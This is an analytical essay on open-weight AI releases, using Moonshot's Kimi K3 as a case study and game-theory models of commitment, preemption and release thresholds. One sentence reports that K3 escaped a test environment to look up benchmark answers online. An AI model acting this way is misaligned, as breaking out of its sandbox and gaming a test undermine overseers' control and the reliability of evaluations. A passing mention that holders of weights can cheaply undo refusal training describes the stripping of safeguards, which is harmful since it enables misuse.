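# Open-weight AI release as an irreversible move between states

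## What an open-weight release is and which part of it cannot be undone

An open-weight release publishes a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download them. Companies in China, the United States and Europe release models this way. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic with their strongest models, keep the weights on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Some analysts therefore treat a release as a strategic move between states that puts the model beyond a rival's export controls (legal limits on sending technology abroad) and forces the rival's companies to compete with a free product.

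### Weights, hosted models and open source

A language model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights layer by layer, and produces a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good and the answers useful. For a large model this can take thousands of chips weeks or months, but the result is a set of files. Anyone who has the files, a program to run the calculation and enough computing power has the whole model and needs nothing more from the company that trained it.

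Customers of a closed model never receive the model's weights. They send text to a data centre and get an answer back, so the developer can read requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer or replace the model overnight. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes a comment in which OpenAI describes using this control, together with Microsoft, to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. OpenAI wrote that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the model on their own machines without dealing with the developer.

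Full open source requires more than open weights. Software developers use the term for work whose licence lets anyone use it for any purpose, and many of them also expect an open-source AI model to come with its training code and enough information about its training data to rebuild it. Most open-weight releases do not meet this standard. People who download the model can run and alter it, but they are not given what they would need to train a similar one from scratch.

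### The Kimi K3 release

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a large and well-documented case. Moonshot announced the model in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* on 16 July 2026, giving its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). It opened the model as a hosted service that day and promised to release the weight files by 27 July. It met that deadline, according to Chang (2026), *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. The files went up on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish models, and came to 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

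For eleven days, then, K3 was a closed model whose weights Moonshot had promised to release, and Moonshot could still have broken that promise. Other companies have not kept theirs. In *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, the analyst firm RedMonk notes that Meta never released the weights of its Behemoth model. It also found that American developers who do publish weights often take a hundred days or more after announcing a model, while Chinese developers take 10 to 14. The irreversible step is posting the files, and an announcement is only evidence that it will happen.

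Moonshot published a technical report on its training methods and three pieces of its training software along with the weights, according to its release-day statement, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried as *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"). The statement lists no training data. The licence also has restrictions that an open-source licence cannot have, and Willison credits the company for consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

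Within those limits, the licence that Moonshot AI attached to the files lets anyone copy, modify, redistribute and sell the model free of charge. A business that hosts language models for others must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use, so a company or ministry that runs K3 only for itself does not have to pay or notify Moonshot. The licence has no clause for withdrawing the permission later.

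Outsiders began building on the files at once. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the software project LMSYS, announced one tool for running the model and another for training it further. Both were ready on launch day after joint work with Moonshot and NVIDIA. Another project, vLLM, published a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead, which K3 then checks. On the test setup in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the helper raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Outsiders can also make changes that the developer doesn't want. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) warned that people who hold the weights can reverse that training cheaply and fairly easily, because the training mostly leaves the underlying abilities in place.

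### Downloading is not the same as using

K3 fits on a few hard drives, but running it takes a small data-centre installation because it needs so much fast memory. K3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that its layers contain 896 blocks of weights called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the files, reports that each token uses 104 billion weights, under 4 per cent of the total. This greatly reduces the amount of calculation but saves little memory, because the next token may need any of the other experts. To run at a reasonable speed, the model must keep all of them in the fast memory attached to the chips.

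Moonshot stores most of the model's 2.8 trillion weights in four bits, or half a byte, each. The weights therefore take up about 1.4 terabytes, and additional data brings the files to 1.56 terabytes. A good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141, so a standard machine with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which is too little to load the model. Two such machines have enough. The user report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes this setup, with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each chip and the remaining memory available for data used while the model runs.

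Newer chips reduce the number needed. According to vLLM, eight of NVIDIA's B300 or eight of AMD's MI355X are enough, though the model "can barely fit" in one B300 machine, and at least sixteen of the slightly older B200 are needed. The cloud company Hyperstack runs K3 on 32 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, an older generation, for 64 dollars an hour, or roughly 560,000 dollars for a year of continuous use. SGLang's installation guide, *Kimi K3*, also covers a setup with 32 of Huawei's Ascend A3 cards, so a user whom the US government has cut off from American chips can run the model on Chinese ones.

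These figures are for one running copy. Serving many users efficiently takes more chips, and Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends linked groups of 64 or more. Almost any government, large university or mid-sized company could therefore afford to run K3 for its own purposes. Supplying a whole population would take a great many chips, which publishing the weights does not provide.

Most people who use K3 will rent it from a provider that has the chips to run it. On release day, Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. These hosts can read requests and refuse customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. The release has moved that power from one company to whoever hosts the model, and some of the hosts are in the rival state. For example, Google Cloud published instructions for running K3 on its machines.

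### What goes for good and what stays

The first thing a developer loses by releasing weights is the ability to recall them. Moonshot could take K3 off Hugging Face, but everyone who had a copy would still have it and could pass it on. NTIA illustrated this with Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. BitTorrent has no central store for a court or ministry to shut down.

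The developer also loses the ability to monitor copies that other people run and to decide who has one. Weights published for students and small businesses are also available to the armed forces of any state that can get a few dozen chips. In 2024, the US government's NTIA warned that "countries of concern" could put American weights to military and intelligence use without the developers knowing. It added that nobody knew how much these models would add to what such countries could already do. Chinese releases carry the same exposure, since the Pentagon can download K3 as easily as anyone else can.

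A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to correct every copy of it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, after the weights were out, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can change the K3 on its own servers but not the copies on anyone else's.

Moonshot could, however, decide what to put into its next model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training, appeared as a hosted service on 23 October 2026, and its weights were public by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to release the weights. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, according to Constantin, the released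 version solved 81 per cent of the tasks and a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5 per cent. This was a real but modest restraint, since K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent and, by Moonshot's count, a competing open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, already solved 85.7 per cent. A careful publisher can limit what its own release adds, but the capability that is freely available depends on the most capable model anyone has released.

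The developer also keeps control of hosting. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that Moonshot will retire its hosted K2 models, the generation before K3, by the end of December. Customers who rented K2 from Moonshot have to move, but those who downloaded the weights can keep using them. The developer can also withhold technical support and access to its own chips, and it sets the terms of the next licence, which Moonshot tightened between K2 and K3. It is less certain how far a licence binds anyone after the download. RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, and in any case a licence mainly restrains businesses that a court can reach.

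Once copies of a model's weights have spread, the release is permanent. The most valuable choice the developer keeps is whether to publish again, since a company can drop a policy of open release at any time. Several have changed course, some more than once. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and published it nine months later, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta built a following with its open Llama models and then released Muse Spark as a closed model. Alibaba opened a smaller version of a model it had kept closed. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51 per cent are open in some form.

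If Moonshot stopped publishing today, K3 and K3.1 Pro would remain available as long as anyone stored them. The copies would keep their abilities but become less useful to a company or a ministry relative to the alternatives, many of which appear within a few months in this field. Discussions of irreversibility often confuse a model's lasting availability with lasting value.

### Who makes the move

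Calling an open-weight release a move "between states" is a simplification, because K3 was published by Moonshot rather than by the Chinese government. Governments can permit, encourage, pay for or forbid a release, and their part in the decision differs in each case. On 17 July, the day after the K3 announcement, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and in the same speech warned about AI's advance. The Wire China, which reported the speech, judged that openness had so far suited both the industry and Beijing, but that limits might now be necessary. According to RedMonk, China also subsidises several of the companies that publish weights, partly through an 8-billion-dollar investment fund. None of this amounts to an order to publish, and the companies have their own commercial motives.

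The US government has also mostly permitted open-weight releases. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, from the same 2024 report, considered three options (restricting open weights, monitoring them closely, and accepting or promoting them) and advised the government against restriction. But two years later, within a week of K3's release, senior American officials were floating a ban on US companies using Chinese models, according to RedMonk.

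A "releasing state" is therefore only a state whose companies publish weights, the "rival state" competes with it, and "third countries" choose between the two states' models. The labels do not imply a plan, and they are not permanently tied to China and the United States, since NVIDIA and other American companies also publish models. Calling a release a state's move requires at least evidence that the government could have stopped it and chose not to, and calling it a strategy requires evidence of purpose.

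### The claim in three parts

The strategic claim joins three statements that could be true or false separately.

1. *A release cannot be reversed.* For the files themselves this is as good as certain once copies have spread, and CNAS was already calling publication "effectively irreversible" in 2024. It is false of a release policy.

2. *A release defeats the rival's controls.* A control on exports works by making someone ask permission before a thing crosses a border, and for a file that anyone can download there is nobody left to ask. The chips that run the file still travel in crates. A government can also try to control use at home, as the proposed American ban would have done. How much of the second statement survives depends on which control one has in mind.

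3. *A release sets the baseline*, meaning the capability and price that the best freely available model gives everyone, below which competitors cannot sell. "Free" here refers to the weights, since somebody must still pay for the chips. On release day most of the outside hosts charged the same as Moonshot, 3 dollars per million tokens of input and 15 per million of output, so the first effect of publication was a wider choice of suppliers at an unchanged price. Three months later Moonshot itself offered K3.1 Pro at 2 dollars and 10, according to TrustList.

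The first statement makes the other two much stronger, but it does not establish them. A state could irrevocably publish a model that everyone could already get elsewhere, and nothing would change. The third statement also depends on continued releases. A baseline stays near the frontier, the level of the best existing models, only while new releases keep coming, and the publisher can end its policy of releasing models whenever it likes.

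## Commitment and preemption in game theory, applied to a release

Giving up an option usually leaves a player no better off, unless someone else sees it happen and acts differently as a result. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, has several classic accounts of this exception. They help distinguish cases where publishing weights would change a rival state's behavior from cases where it would only give something away.

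### Giving up a choice to change someone else's

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described tactics that rest on "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one of his examples, a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can announce a limit of 16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit 5,000 dollars for paying more than 16,000. A price of 16,001 would now cost the buyer 21,001 in all, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows about the bet can take 16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gets a better price by making some of their own options worse.

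The tactic works only if the sacrifice is real, the other side can see and understand it, and the other side still has a decision to make. A secret bet would only restrict the buyer. Schelling borrowed a term from accident law, the "last clear chance", for the final moment at which somebody could still prevent a collision. A player who commits leaves that chance to the opponent. In his later book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling insisted that commitment works only by changing what the second player expects, and therefore which choice is best. Commitment does not win by itself, because the second player remains free to choose.

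Posting a model's weights is much like a commitment in game theory, because everyone can see it happen, nobody can recall the copies, and the next decision belongs to others. It does not require a plan. Schelling remarked that an observer can seldom tell whether someone used such a tactic by calculation, by intuition or by accident. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 could therefore change the best policy for Washington even if nobody in Beijing had thought about it. Whether it does, and whether China gains, depends on what each side stands to win and lose.

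### A worked game

In this game, a releasing state can withhold a strong model or publish its weights, and a rival state can keep or relax its export controls on advanced chips. Each cell of the table below lists the releasing state's payoff first and the rival's second, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative, and for most of what follows only their order matters.

| | Rival keeps controls | Rival relaxes controls |
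|---|---|---|
| **State withholds** | 2, 5 | 5, 3 |
| **State releases** | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |

These numbers would fit a case in which the controls reduce sales by the rival's chipmakers, and the rival accepts that loss while the controls help keep strong models scarce. If the state withholds its model, the rival does better keeping the controls (5) than relaxing them (3). If the state publishes, the controls still reduce sales but no longer keep strong models scarce, so the rival does slightly better relaxing them (3) than keeping them (2). Getting the chips is worth 3 to the releasing state whether or not it publishes. Publishing lowers its payoff by 1 whether or not the rival relaxes the controls, because its companies lose some customers and foreign armed forces can download the model.

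Suppose first that both sides choose at the same time. Withholding gives the releasing state one point more whatever the rival does (2 rather than 1, or 5 rather than 4), so it withholds. The rival can predict this, so it keeps its controls. The releasing state gets 2 and the rival gets 5. Game theorists call this result an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

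If the releasing state posts the weights before the rival decides, the top row of the table is no longer available. The rival can keep its controls and get 2 or relax them and get 3, so it relaxes them. The releasing state gets 4, twice what it had before, and the rival's payoff falls from 5 to 3.

Once the rival has relaxed its controls, the releasing state would rather have withheld the model, which would give it 5 instead of 4. The release gets the rival to relax its controls only because the state cannot recall the files. If it could, it would do so, and a rival that foresaw this would keep its controls in place, returning the two sides to payoffs of 2 and 5.

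The rival can use the same tactic. If it writes its controls into a law that it cannot quickly amend before the weights appear, the releasing state will withhold, because withholding gives it 2 and releasing gives it 1. The danger is that both states commit at once. Schelling imagined two bargainers whose binding final offers cross in the post, making a sale impossible. If the states do the same, the weights are released under controls that the rival cannot quickly lift, and each side gets its lowest payoff in the table.

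A threat to release would serve the releasing state better than a release if the rival believed the threat. Suppose the state could bind itself to publish if the rival kept its controls and to withhold if the rival relaxed them. The rival would again choose between payoffs of 2 and 3 and would relax, but this time the state would get 5 without publishing anything. However, carrying out the threat would reduce the state's payoff from 2 to 1, so the rival has good reason to doubt it. For Schelling, the defining feature of a threat is that the player declares an intention to do something it would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. A release doesn't depend on the rival's belief because it has already happened, but afterward the state can no longer threaten to release that model.

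### What happens when the numbers change

Changing a single entry in the table can change the result. If the rival's payoff from keeping controls after a release rises from 2 to 4 and nothing else changes, the rival keeps its controls, because 4 is more than 3. The releasing state then gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have had by withholding. A state that foresees this does not publish. If a state publishes because it misjudged the rival's response, it cannot undo the release.

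This is a serious possibility for chip controls. They are partly meant to slow the training of the next model and limit how many people can use the present one, and publishing weights supplies no chips for training or use. The more a rival values slowing training and limiting use, the closer its payoff comes to 4. The strategic case for release therefore depends heavily on the 2 in the bottom left cell, which doesn't follow from the fact that published files can't be recovered.

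If the original table is changed only so that publishing raises the releasing state's payoff by 1 instead of lowering it by 1, that state's payoffs in the bottom row become 3 and 6. Releasing is now better whatever the rival does, so the state releases even when both sides choose at the same time. The rival relaxes its controls, as before. Neither the order of the moves nor the permanence of the release affects the outcome, so commitment does not explain it. An analyst who saw only a release followed by a relaxation of controls could not tell this case from the original without knowing whether publishing itself helped or hurt the releasing state.

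If publishing lowers the state's payoff by *c*, a successful release gives it 5 − *c*, compared with 2 from withholding. Release therefore makes sense as a commitment between these cases, when *c* is above zero and below 3. If *c* is above 3, the state does better by withholding, even if release would completely change the rival's policy.

The releasing state also has to guess its rival's preferences. Schelling warned that a player often cannot know how badly an adversary would dislike some outcome, even when the adversary desperately wants the player to know. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will relax its controls after a release. In the original game, the state's expected payoff from publishing is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which exceeds the payoff of 2 from withholding only if *p* is more than one third. If publishing subtracts 2 from the state's payoff instead of 1, *p* must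 be more than two thirds.

The variations yield three tests for calling a release a commitment aimed at a rival state.

1. *Does release cost the releaser?* The comparison is with withholding the same model while the rival's conduct stays as it is. If release pays on those terms, ordinary self-interest is enough to explain it.

2. *Does release change the rival's best response?* Harm to the rival is not sufficient. In the version where the rival gets 4 from keeping its controls, the release still costs it a point, since it had 5 before, and it carries on as it was.

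3. *Is release irreversible in the respect that matters?* The rival has to be responding to the thing that nobody can undo. If it is responding to this model's availability, the release qualifies. If it is responding to an expected series of future models, the permanence of the present files is beside the point.

### Investment that a rival has to reckon with

The third test matters most for the claim that a release sets a baseline of capability and price. The nearest classical model comes from *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit 1979, published in the *Economic Journal* in 1980), which studies an established firm facing one possible newcomer. The established firm builds factory capacity before the newcomer decides whether to enter, and can later add to it but not reduce it. Once the firm has paid for the plant, each further unit costs it only labour and materials, so it will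 want to produce a lot even if the newcomer arrives. The newcomer can see the plant, expects low prices, and enters on a smaller scale or stays away.

In an earlier model, published by Michael Spence in 1977, the established firm kept spare capacity idle unless a competitor entered. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain that Dixit found a flaw in this model. After a competitor entered, flooding the market would hurt the established firm too, so it would choose not to. Capacity therefore deters entry only to the extent that the firm would want to use it after entry.

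*Spence Dixit Model*, by the economist Matilde Machado, illustrates the role of irreversibility with a numerical example. Two firms choose capacities, and the market price is 1 minus their total capacity. If they choose at the same time, each builds 1/3 and earns a profit of 1/9. If one chooses first, it builds 1/2 and the other's best response is to build 1/4, so the leader earns 1/8 and the follower 1/16. The leader then has the same kind of regret as the state in the worked game. It would like to cut its capacity to 3/8, which would raise its profit to 9/64, but it keeps its lead only because it cannot make that cut. Moving first also does not keep the second firm out of the market, though that firm enters at a smaller size.

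A published model is like such a plant in that a company hoping to train and sell a similar model must expect to compete with the free one for as long as anyone hosts it, even if the original developer goes bankrupt. The publisher does not have to do anything more, so the flaw in Spence's argument does not apply.

A release differs from Dixit's factory in two large ways, however. First, Dixit's firm owns its plant and collects the profit from keeping others out, whereas a publisher hands the asset to everyone, including the companies it might want to discourage. The publisher can gain only indirectly, for example through a change in a government's policy or through new customers. Second, Dixit assumes a lasting plant that yields steady profits, while better models soon overtake a published one. A company deciding today whether to train a frontier model will sell it months from now, so the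 prospect of later releases, rather than the current one, would discourage it. An announced intention to keep publishing is therefore closer to Spence's idle capacity than to Dixit's plant.

### Why one release says little about the next

Suppose the releasing state declares that its companies will always publish their best models. In the worked game, it gains one point each time it breaks its word. Schelling considered commitments in which a player attaches a limited penalty to changing course. Such a commitment holds if the penalty is larger than the gain from changing course. If the penalty is smaller, everyone can see that the player will change course anyway and take the penalty. Here, the penalty for abandoning the policy would have to be more than one point.

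A developer that stops publishing its models' weights may lose the goodwill of programmers who built tools for them, or customers who chose it because its models were open. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2005) builds a general model from penalties like these. Players may change their minds as often as they wish but incur a penalty each time, so their power to commit comes from the penalty rather than from a rule that gives one player the first binding move. On this view, a release policy binds a developer only to the extent that dropping it would hurt the developer. That penalty can be modest, and Meta kept Muse Spark closed despite the following it had won with Llama.

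The temptation to withhold may also grow as a developer's models improve, because selling exclusive access to them and keeping them from foreign armed forces may both become worth more. A penalty of 2 would hold the state to its policy while withholding was worth 1, but not once it was worth 3.

A successful release can weaken the case for another. If the rival has relaxed its controls, the releasing state has what it wanted, and a further release would lower its payoff by one point with no new benefit, unless the rival would otherwise restore the controls. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that when a promise is valuable only because it influences someone, there is no general reason to expect the promiser to want to keep it after that person has acted. Repeated dealings between the same states can supply a reason by putting a reputation at stake, but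 the commitment then depends on that reputation rather than on the permanence of any one release.

The rival can change course too by tightening controls again, although it cannot recover the chips it has already sold. In the worked game, it has no reason to do so while the published model is good enough to make the controls pointless. As newer models overtake that one, the rival's payoffs move back towards those in the top row, where keeping controls is worth 5 and relaxing them is worth 3. The concession may therefore last only as long as the model is competitive.

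Past releases still show that publishing suited a company or a government under the conditions of the time, and a rival may reasonably forecast more releases. The rival can plan around that forecast but should revise it when those conditions change.

### A second supplier as a promise to customers

A player can make a commitment to reassure customers as well as to deter rivals. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) analysed a monopolist with a new product that customers can use only after spending money on setup, such as training staff or redesigning equipment. Once customers have spent it, the monopolist can raise the price and they will pay. Customers who foresee this may never adopt the product. The monopolist can reassure them by committing in advance to later competition, for instance by licensing a second company to make the product. Farrell and Gallini found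 that this can raise the monopolist's profits when the setup costs are large. When those costs are small, the monopolist can typically earn as much without the commitment.

An invented example shows why the size matters. A product is worth 10 a year to a customer for two years and costs nothing to supply. The seller can give it away but cannot pay people to take it.

Suppose a product is worth 10 a year to a customer for two years and costs the customer 12 to set up. A lone seller will charge 10 in the second year, because by then the customer has already paid for setup and loses nothing by paying that price. The customer can therefore benefit only in the first year, and since even a free first year is worth less than the setup cost, the customer won't buy and the seller earns nothing. If the seller invites a second supplier to compete in the second year and drive the price to zero, the customer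 can count on 20 of benefit in total and will pay the seller up to 8 in the first year.

With a setup cost of 4, the second supplier is unnecessary because a low introductory price can replace the commitment. A lone seller can charge 6 in the first year and 10 in the second, for a total of 16. With a competitor in the second year, it can charge 16 at the start and nothing later, for the same total.

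Publishing weights goes further than licensing one competitor, since anybody with enough chips can become the second supplier. A ministry in a third country that builds its services around K3 has some protection against a price rise, the retirement of the hosted version, or an order from Beijing to cut off its access. That protection matters most to users who would lose a lot by switching models, such as a government that has spent a year testing the model and connecting it to its records. It matters much less to a small business that rents models through a marketplace like OpenRouter and can easily try another.

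Moonshot's licence weakens the assurance. Large hosting companies are best able to keep prices down, but they need a separate agreement, which Moonshot can charge for or refuse. The ministry is best protected if it runs the model itself. The assurance also covers only the published version, so a customer who will need its successor has to rely on Moonshot's future choices.

This argument gives a company a commercial reason to publish even if no foreign government changes its policy, which bears on the first of the three tests. If Moonshot gains more from reassured customers than it loses by giving up exclusive control, release is profitable even with American controls unchanged, and there is no sacrifice that a theory about states needs to explain. The release can still be a real commitment to customers. Moonshot would be better off keeping the power to raise prices if customers behaved the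 same either way, but it gives up that power because they will then behave differently. An analyst who calls a release a commitment therefore has to say whose response it was meant to change.

### A race to release first

So far only one state has had a model to publish. If two states have one, and each wants third countries to build on its model, they may compete over who releases first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, provided the standard game-theoretic model of such races. Two firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time, so both have a reason to wait, but the firm that adopts first earns more while it is the only adopter. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, set out the assumptions this line of work shares: each firm moves once, cannot undo the move, sees immediately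 when the other has moved, and cannot commit in advance to a date.

Suppose that a state with no competitor would publish in December. Being first is worth 10 in December and 2 less for each month earlier, because an earlier model is weaker and has had less testing. Being second is worth 4. If one state plans to publish in December, the other does better by publishing in November, for 8. Knowing this, the first would publish in October, for 6. In September, being first is worth 4, the same as being second, so neither state gains by going earlier still. One state therefore publishes three months too early, and the advantage of 6 that made both states want to be first is gone.

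Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization, the rent being the extra profit from leading. They showed that it holds for two firms but not, in general, for three or more. They also found that a race is not inevitable. If being first is worth at most 8, and two states that wait and publish together later would get 9 each, neither gains by jumping ahead. Both can then wait, provided each expects the other to wait.

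Releases fit part of this description. Posting the files is public and final, and a developer in a hurry can publish something weaker or less tested. But developers can move more than once, so one that loses the race in July can publish a better model in October. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied firms competing for a single invention and found that under some conditions a tiny head start is enough to make rivals give up. The outcome depends on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader. AI developers overtake one another often, and an open release makes overtaking easier, because the follower can study the leader's files and train them further. Smirnov and Wait allow for games in which the second mover earns more than the first. In such a game, developers would be tempted to let somebody else publish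 first.

The race model therefore requires an advantage that lasts through the next few releases. The setup costs in the second-supplier argument could provide one, if governments and companies that had built on one country's models found it expensive to switch to another's. Two states competing for those users might then each release a model sooner than it would have without a rival.

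## Formal models of when releasing a model pays

The worked game in the previous section assumed, without explanation, that publishing a model lowers the releasing state's payoff by one point. Whether release could work as a commitment depended on that figure. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 partly explain it, because each sets out what a release gives to the developer, its competitors or the wider public. Most of their numbers are illustrations or estimates, so the conditions the papers derive are more useful than the figures.

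### A race in which only the lead counts

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, describe a race between "AI development teams", a term that covers both companies and countries. Each team has a position, a single number for its scientific progress. A team that opens its model gains from outsiders, who fix bugs, suggest improvements and may want to come and work for it. Its competitors gain too, because they can study the model and build on it. The position of team *i* at the end is

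μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

Here dᵢ is the position the team reaches through its own research, and aᵢ is 1 if it opens its model and 0 otherwise. The team gains δᵢ from opening its own model and Δⱼᵢ from each other team *j* that opens one. Its payoff is its position minus that of its best competitor, so the payoff is negative when the team is behind, and progress that leaves the gap unchanged does not raise it.

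When every team is closed, a team gains by opening its model if its own position would rise by more than its best competitor's. Suppose the leader is at 10 and a laggard is at 6. The laggard would benefit from releasing its model if that raised its own position by 1 and the leader's by 0.5. The leader would not benefit if releasing its model raised its own position by 1 and the laggard's by 3, because the laggard has more to learn.

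| | Leader | Laggard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both closed | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the laggard releases | 10.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Only the leader releases | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The laggard releases its model because that narrows the gap, and the leader stays closed. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude more generally that teams further behind in the race have more reason to open their models.

That lesson depends on Mladenovic and colleagues' assumption that a leader learns little from a weaker team's model. With only two teams, the starting positions cancel out, and the choice depends only on whether the releasing team gains more than the other. A laggard at 1 would make the same choice as a laggard at 9 if the gains were the same. The assumption is reasonable for a team far behind, but a team just behind the leader may have found a training method that the leader lacks. If the laggard's release gained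 the leader 1.5 instead of 0.5, the gap would grow to 4.5 and the laggard would stay closed.

Starting positions matter once there are three teams. For example, suppose the leader is at 10, the second team is at 6 and the third is at 2, and the leader's release would raise their scores by 1, 0.5 and 3 respectively. The leader would rise to 11 and the third team to 5, still behind the second team's 6.5. The leader's margin over its best competitor would grow from 4 to 4.5, so the leader releases. If the third team had started at 5, it would rise to 8 and the leader's margin would fall to 3, so the leader would stay closed.

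In that last case, the leader could do even better with a partial release. Mladenovic and colleagues let openness take any value between 0 and 1, and they count open weights as partial openness. At 0.4, the leader reaches 10.4 and both competitors reach 6.2, a margin of 4.2. Any further openness helps the third team more than the leader. A developer might approximate this by publishing its weights but keeping its training methods private.

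The result also depends on whether the players are companies or countries, so a company and its government can disagree about a release even when both care only about winning the race. Suppose a Chinese company's release gains the company 1 unit and its closest competitor, also Chinese, 3. The company loses ground, so it should keep the model closed. If the Chinese government cares about how good the best Chinese model is, it could welcome the same release, provided American companies gain little from it.

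In this model, a team releases only when doing so improves its standing if everyone else's choices stay the same. The laggard's release therefore fails the first test for a commitment aimed at a rival state, which was that release should leave the releaser worse off. The leader would lose 2 points of margin by releasing, and a leading state might accept that loss to change a rival government's policy. But the model contains no such policy, and its result is the same whether or not anyone can recall a release.

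Mladenovic and colleagues also assume that every team knows all the gains in advance, and that the gain from one release does not depend on what others have published. The second assumption is doubtful in a field with many open models. A competitor that can already download a similar model learns less from another one, so the next developer loses less by releasing its own.

### Whom withholding delays

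The sooner a rival would have had something as good anyway, the less it gains from a release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a formal model around this waiting time. A laboratory has already trained an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and the decision-maker is a planner who weighs benefits and harms to society as a whole. The examples come mostly from cybersecurity.

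Three groups could use the model. If the laboratory withholds it, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. Defenders, including thousands of scattered companies and volunteer programmers, can also look for one, but often with less money and fewer options. Opportunistic attackers are unlikely to find a substitute and act mainly when a capable model is easy to get.

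Commey gives the first two groups a substitute-acquisition rate, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that a group without a substitute finds one. The average wait is 1/λ. In the main example, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. Each rate combines several routes: building a model, stealing one, training on the answers of a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary, or downloading a foreign release. The rates of independent routes add, so if foreign releases gave adversaries another route with a rate of 1, their total would be 1.95 and their average wait about six months.

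At the original rates, after a year of withholding, adversaries have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release would therefore give defenders the larger expected gain at the end of that year. Adversaries gain more when defenders are the quicker to find substitutes. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much as defenders. In both cases opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full benefit of the model, because they had almost no other way to get a substitute.

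### The threshold and the price of irreversibility

Faster adversaries alone do not justify release. Commey uses a simplified version of the model, in which harm grows in proportion to capability, to derive the threshold for λ, the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, where release becomes better than controlled access. The planner discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. Even if the laboratory withholds its model, adversaries have a substitute during a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted future. When λ is 0.95, that fraction is 73 per cent, and withholding prevents only the harm that adversaries would have done in the other 27 per cent.

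Release is better than control when this fraction, λ/(λ + ρ), is greater than a threshold θ, or equivalently when λ is greater than ρθ/(1 − θ). The threshold θ is how much worse release would be than control if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by all the harm they would do if they had the model from the first day.

For example, suppose adversaries with the model would do 1 unit of harm a year, which adds up to 2.86 units when discounted at 0.35. If release would be 1.43 units worse than control in a world without substitutes, θ is 0.5 and the threshold rate is 0.35. Release is then better than control if adversaries would find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average.

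Commey treats irreversibility as a one-time cost of release. It includes only the expected losses that arise because nobody can recall the copies, and ordinary misuse is counted separately. In the example, an irreversibility cost of 0.5 would raise θ to 0.675 and the threshold rate to 0.73, so release would be better only if adversaries would otherwise wait less than about 1.4 years for a substitute. With a cost of 1.5, control would be better however quickly they found one. There is also no threshold if the benefits of access are so large that release is better even when adversaries have no substitute.

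In Commey's model, unlike in the commitment game, permanence can only count against release, because the planner faces no rival government that might change its policy in response. In the main example, the penalty for permanence is 0.38 for weights with safeguards and 0.52 for weights with minimal restrictions, but Commey describes these and all the other settings as illustrative assumptions.

### A state that already has a substitute

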